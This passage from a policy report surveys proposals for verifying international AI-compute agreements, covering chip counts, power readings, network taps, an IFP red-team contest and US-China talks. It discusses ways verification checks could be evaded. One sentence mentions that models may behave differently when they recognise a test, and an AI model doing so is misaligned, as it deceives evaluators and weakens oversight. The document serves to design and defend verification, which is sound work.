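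Researchers at MIRI put chip tracking first, as in the draft agreement by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025). *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* favours taps and re-execution for more detailed checks. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration tap to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months.

The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, proposes first creating an organisation to do the work, because nobody has a mandate to have verification technology ready when states need it. Its proposed consortium of government, industry and philanthropy would give researchers access to hardware. A single rack can cost more than $3 million, and an ideal cluster for building prototypes might cost tens of millions, which is still less than the $100 million assumed for the reference training run.

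The consortium would also run a contest in which each team would get a small cluster and agree with the others on rules for using it. Teams could win prizes by breaking the rules without being caught, or by proving that another team had broken them. After that, IFP wants a complete data centre built for verification, and a programme at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The DARPA programme would be modelled on Project Vela, the American programme for detecting Soviet nuclear tests.

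The choice between coarse and precise tools depends partly on what the agreement is for. The MIRI proposal by Scher and colleagues aims to halt dangerous advances in AI, and counting chips and closing sites would do much to verify that. IFP wants to limit only the riskiest automated research, and thinks AI might still improve much faster under those limits than it does today. It argues that with current tools, states would need mass inspections or data-centre shutdowns, so "pacing" AI could end up meaning a pause. But the MIRI proposal also needs some precise tools, because it would keep existing AI services running, and an inspector who counts chips can't tell whether they are serving users or training a new model.

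Coarse tools have advantages besides speed. Power readings reveal less about a developer's methods than logs of its computation do. The workshop report also argues that outside measurements may be harder to manipulate than attestations from hardware in a building the adversary controls.

IFP accepts that a deal may come before the precise tools are ready. Intelligence agencies would then have to do much of the checking, and they would have to look for undeclared data centres even if the tools were ready. Starting with chip counts and power readings therefore seems sensible, as long as engineers keep testing more precise methods.

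By IFP's optimistic count, barely 50 people in the world work on technical verification of AI. Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* reports on a workshop of about 40 people in Berkeley. The participants mostly agreed on a minimum design but found the field short of talent and money. They did not agree on whether a working system would change political leaders' decisions.

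### What have the two governments asked for?

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, asking the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. IFP notes that the letter gives no detailed case for its claims and that many policies would satisfy its request. The signatories were asking for the option to slow down, and a government could agree to that without choosing a technique or a limit.

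The official talks between the United States and China are less ambitious. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* traces them to the summit between Presidents Trump and Xi in Beijing in May 2026. In September, after negotiations in New York, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides had formalised the dialogue and would meet again in Shenzhen. According to Qazinform's *US, China agree to establish AI security framework ahead of Washington summit*, the next step was to define shared protocols for threats such as uncontrollable AI agents and non-state groups with biological weapons.

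Shortly before the Shenzhen summit, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) adds that they had agreed on a direct channel for reporting serious incidents. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. A channel like this could prevent misunderstandings, but each state would still decide what to report.

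Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen for about an hour on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included that agreement. Such a promise would be hard to check, since Harack and colleagues expect detailed rules on mobile AI devices in weapons to face severe political obstacles. It is unclear whether the AI dialogue held its own session in Shenzhen. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

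Trump also used the regional summit in Shenzhen to oppose "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Xi called for the United States and China to prevent security risks together and keep AI under human control, in remarks carried by Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Neither position commits a government to inspections or technical checks.

Neither government appears to have adopted any of these techniques for an agreement. The closest American step is the March 2026 research agreement between the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and OpenMined, whose goal is voluntary standards. Either government could be funding related work in secret or under another name.

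### What Chinese researchers say

Dong (2026), of Tsinghua University in Beijing, argues in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* that rivals should build verification before they trust each other. Beijing sees tests based on American companies' closed models as serving those companies' interests, while Washington finds little reassurance in a Chinese safety pledge without outside checks. Dong wants scientists from China, the United States, Europe, Singapore and elsewhere to decide together which abilities to test and how to test them without exposing model weights, and says the checks should be "continuous, independent and jointly designed".

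Dong is too optimistic about the state of the tools. Cryptography can already prove some facts about a model without revealing its weights, but it can't yet prove how a developer trained a frontier model. Dong does acknowledge that verification is at an early stage and that models may behave differently when they recognise a test.

CISS, the Tsinghua research centre where Dong works, has also published an article that describes the two countries as beginning to agree on the importance of AI safety. However, interest among policy scholars does not imply engineering capacity. According to Cankaya's account of the Berkeley workshop, participants considered the Chinese community working on treaty verification "essentially nonexistent" at the time.

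### Who can build tools that both sides trust?

If one side builds a verification tool, the other has to rely on it, like a warhead inspector who has to use the host's detector. IFP wants American intelligence agencies to attack its proposed data centre to find weaknesses. The agencies would be good at this, but they might keep a serious flaw secret for their own use, and China would have to allow for that. In the same agenda, IFP calls for tighter controls on chips and a longer American lead. Dong complains that the language of AI safety already helps to justify export controls and protect American firms, so Beijing would probably be suspicious of tools from such a programme, however well they worked.

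Open designs would help because each state could build copies and attack them in private. The workshop report suggests open designs for sensors and other key components, and Lucid plans to publish its design. Both states would still have to inspect the installed equipment to check that it matches the published design.

Another approach avoids parts that both sides must trust. The tap design by Cankaya and colleagues uses simple glass splitters and gets its random numbers from a coin-flip protocol. Suppose the two sides need a number from 0 to 99. Each picks one in secret, commits to it and then reveals it. If they pick 62 and 75, the sum is 137, and dropping the hundred gives 37. The result is unpredictable as long as one side chose at random. A side that dislikes the result could refuse to reveal its number, so the rules should treat a refusal as a failed check.

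Rival countries could also develop the tools together. Bucknall and colleagues consider verification one of the more suitable areas of AI safety research for such cooperation. In a Safe AI Forum paper, Shih and colleagues, who include Chinese and Western scholars, discuss how to organise research that both sides trust. They expect practical arrangements to require more testing and more contact with governments and industry.

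Amodo points to the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. In an AI version, each country could run a small cluster and let the other try to detect forbidden work on it. Both might use the H200, the chip in Amodo's rack, since VOA reports that Washington has allowed some licensed sales of it to China. A third country could host the first trials. Each side would have a reason to save its best attacks for later, so a system that passed a joint test could still have weaknesses that one side already knew about.
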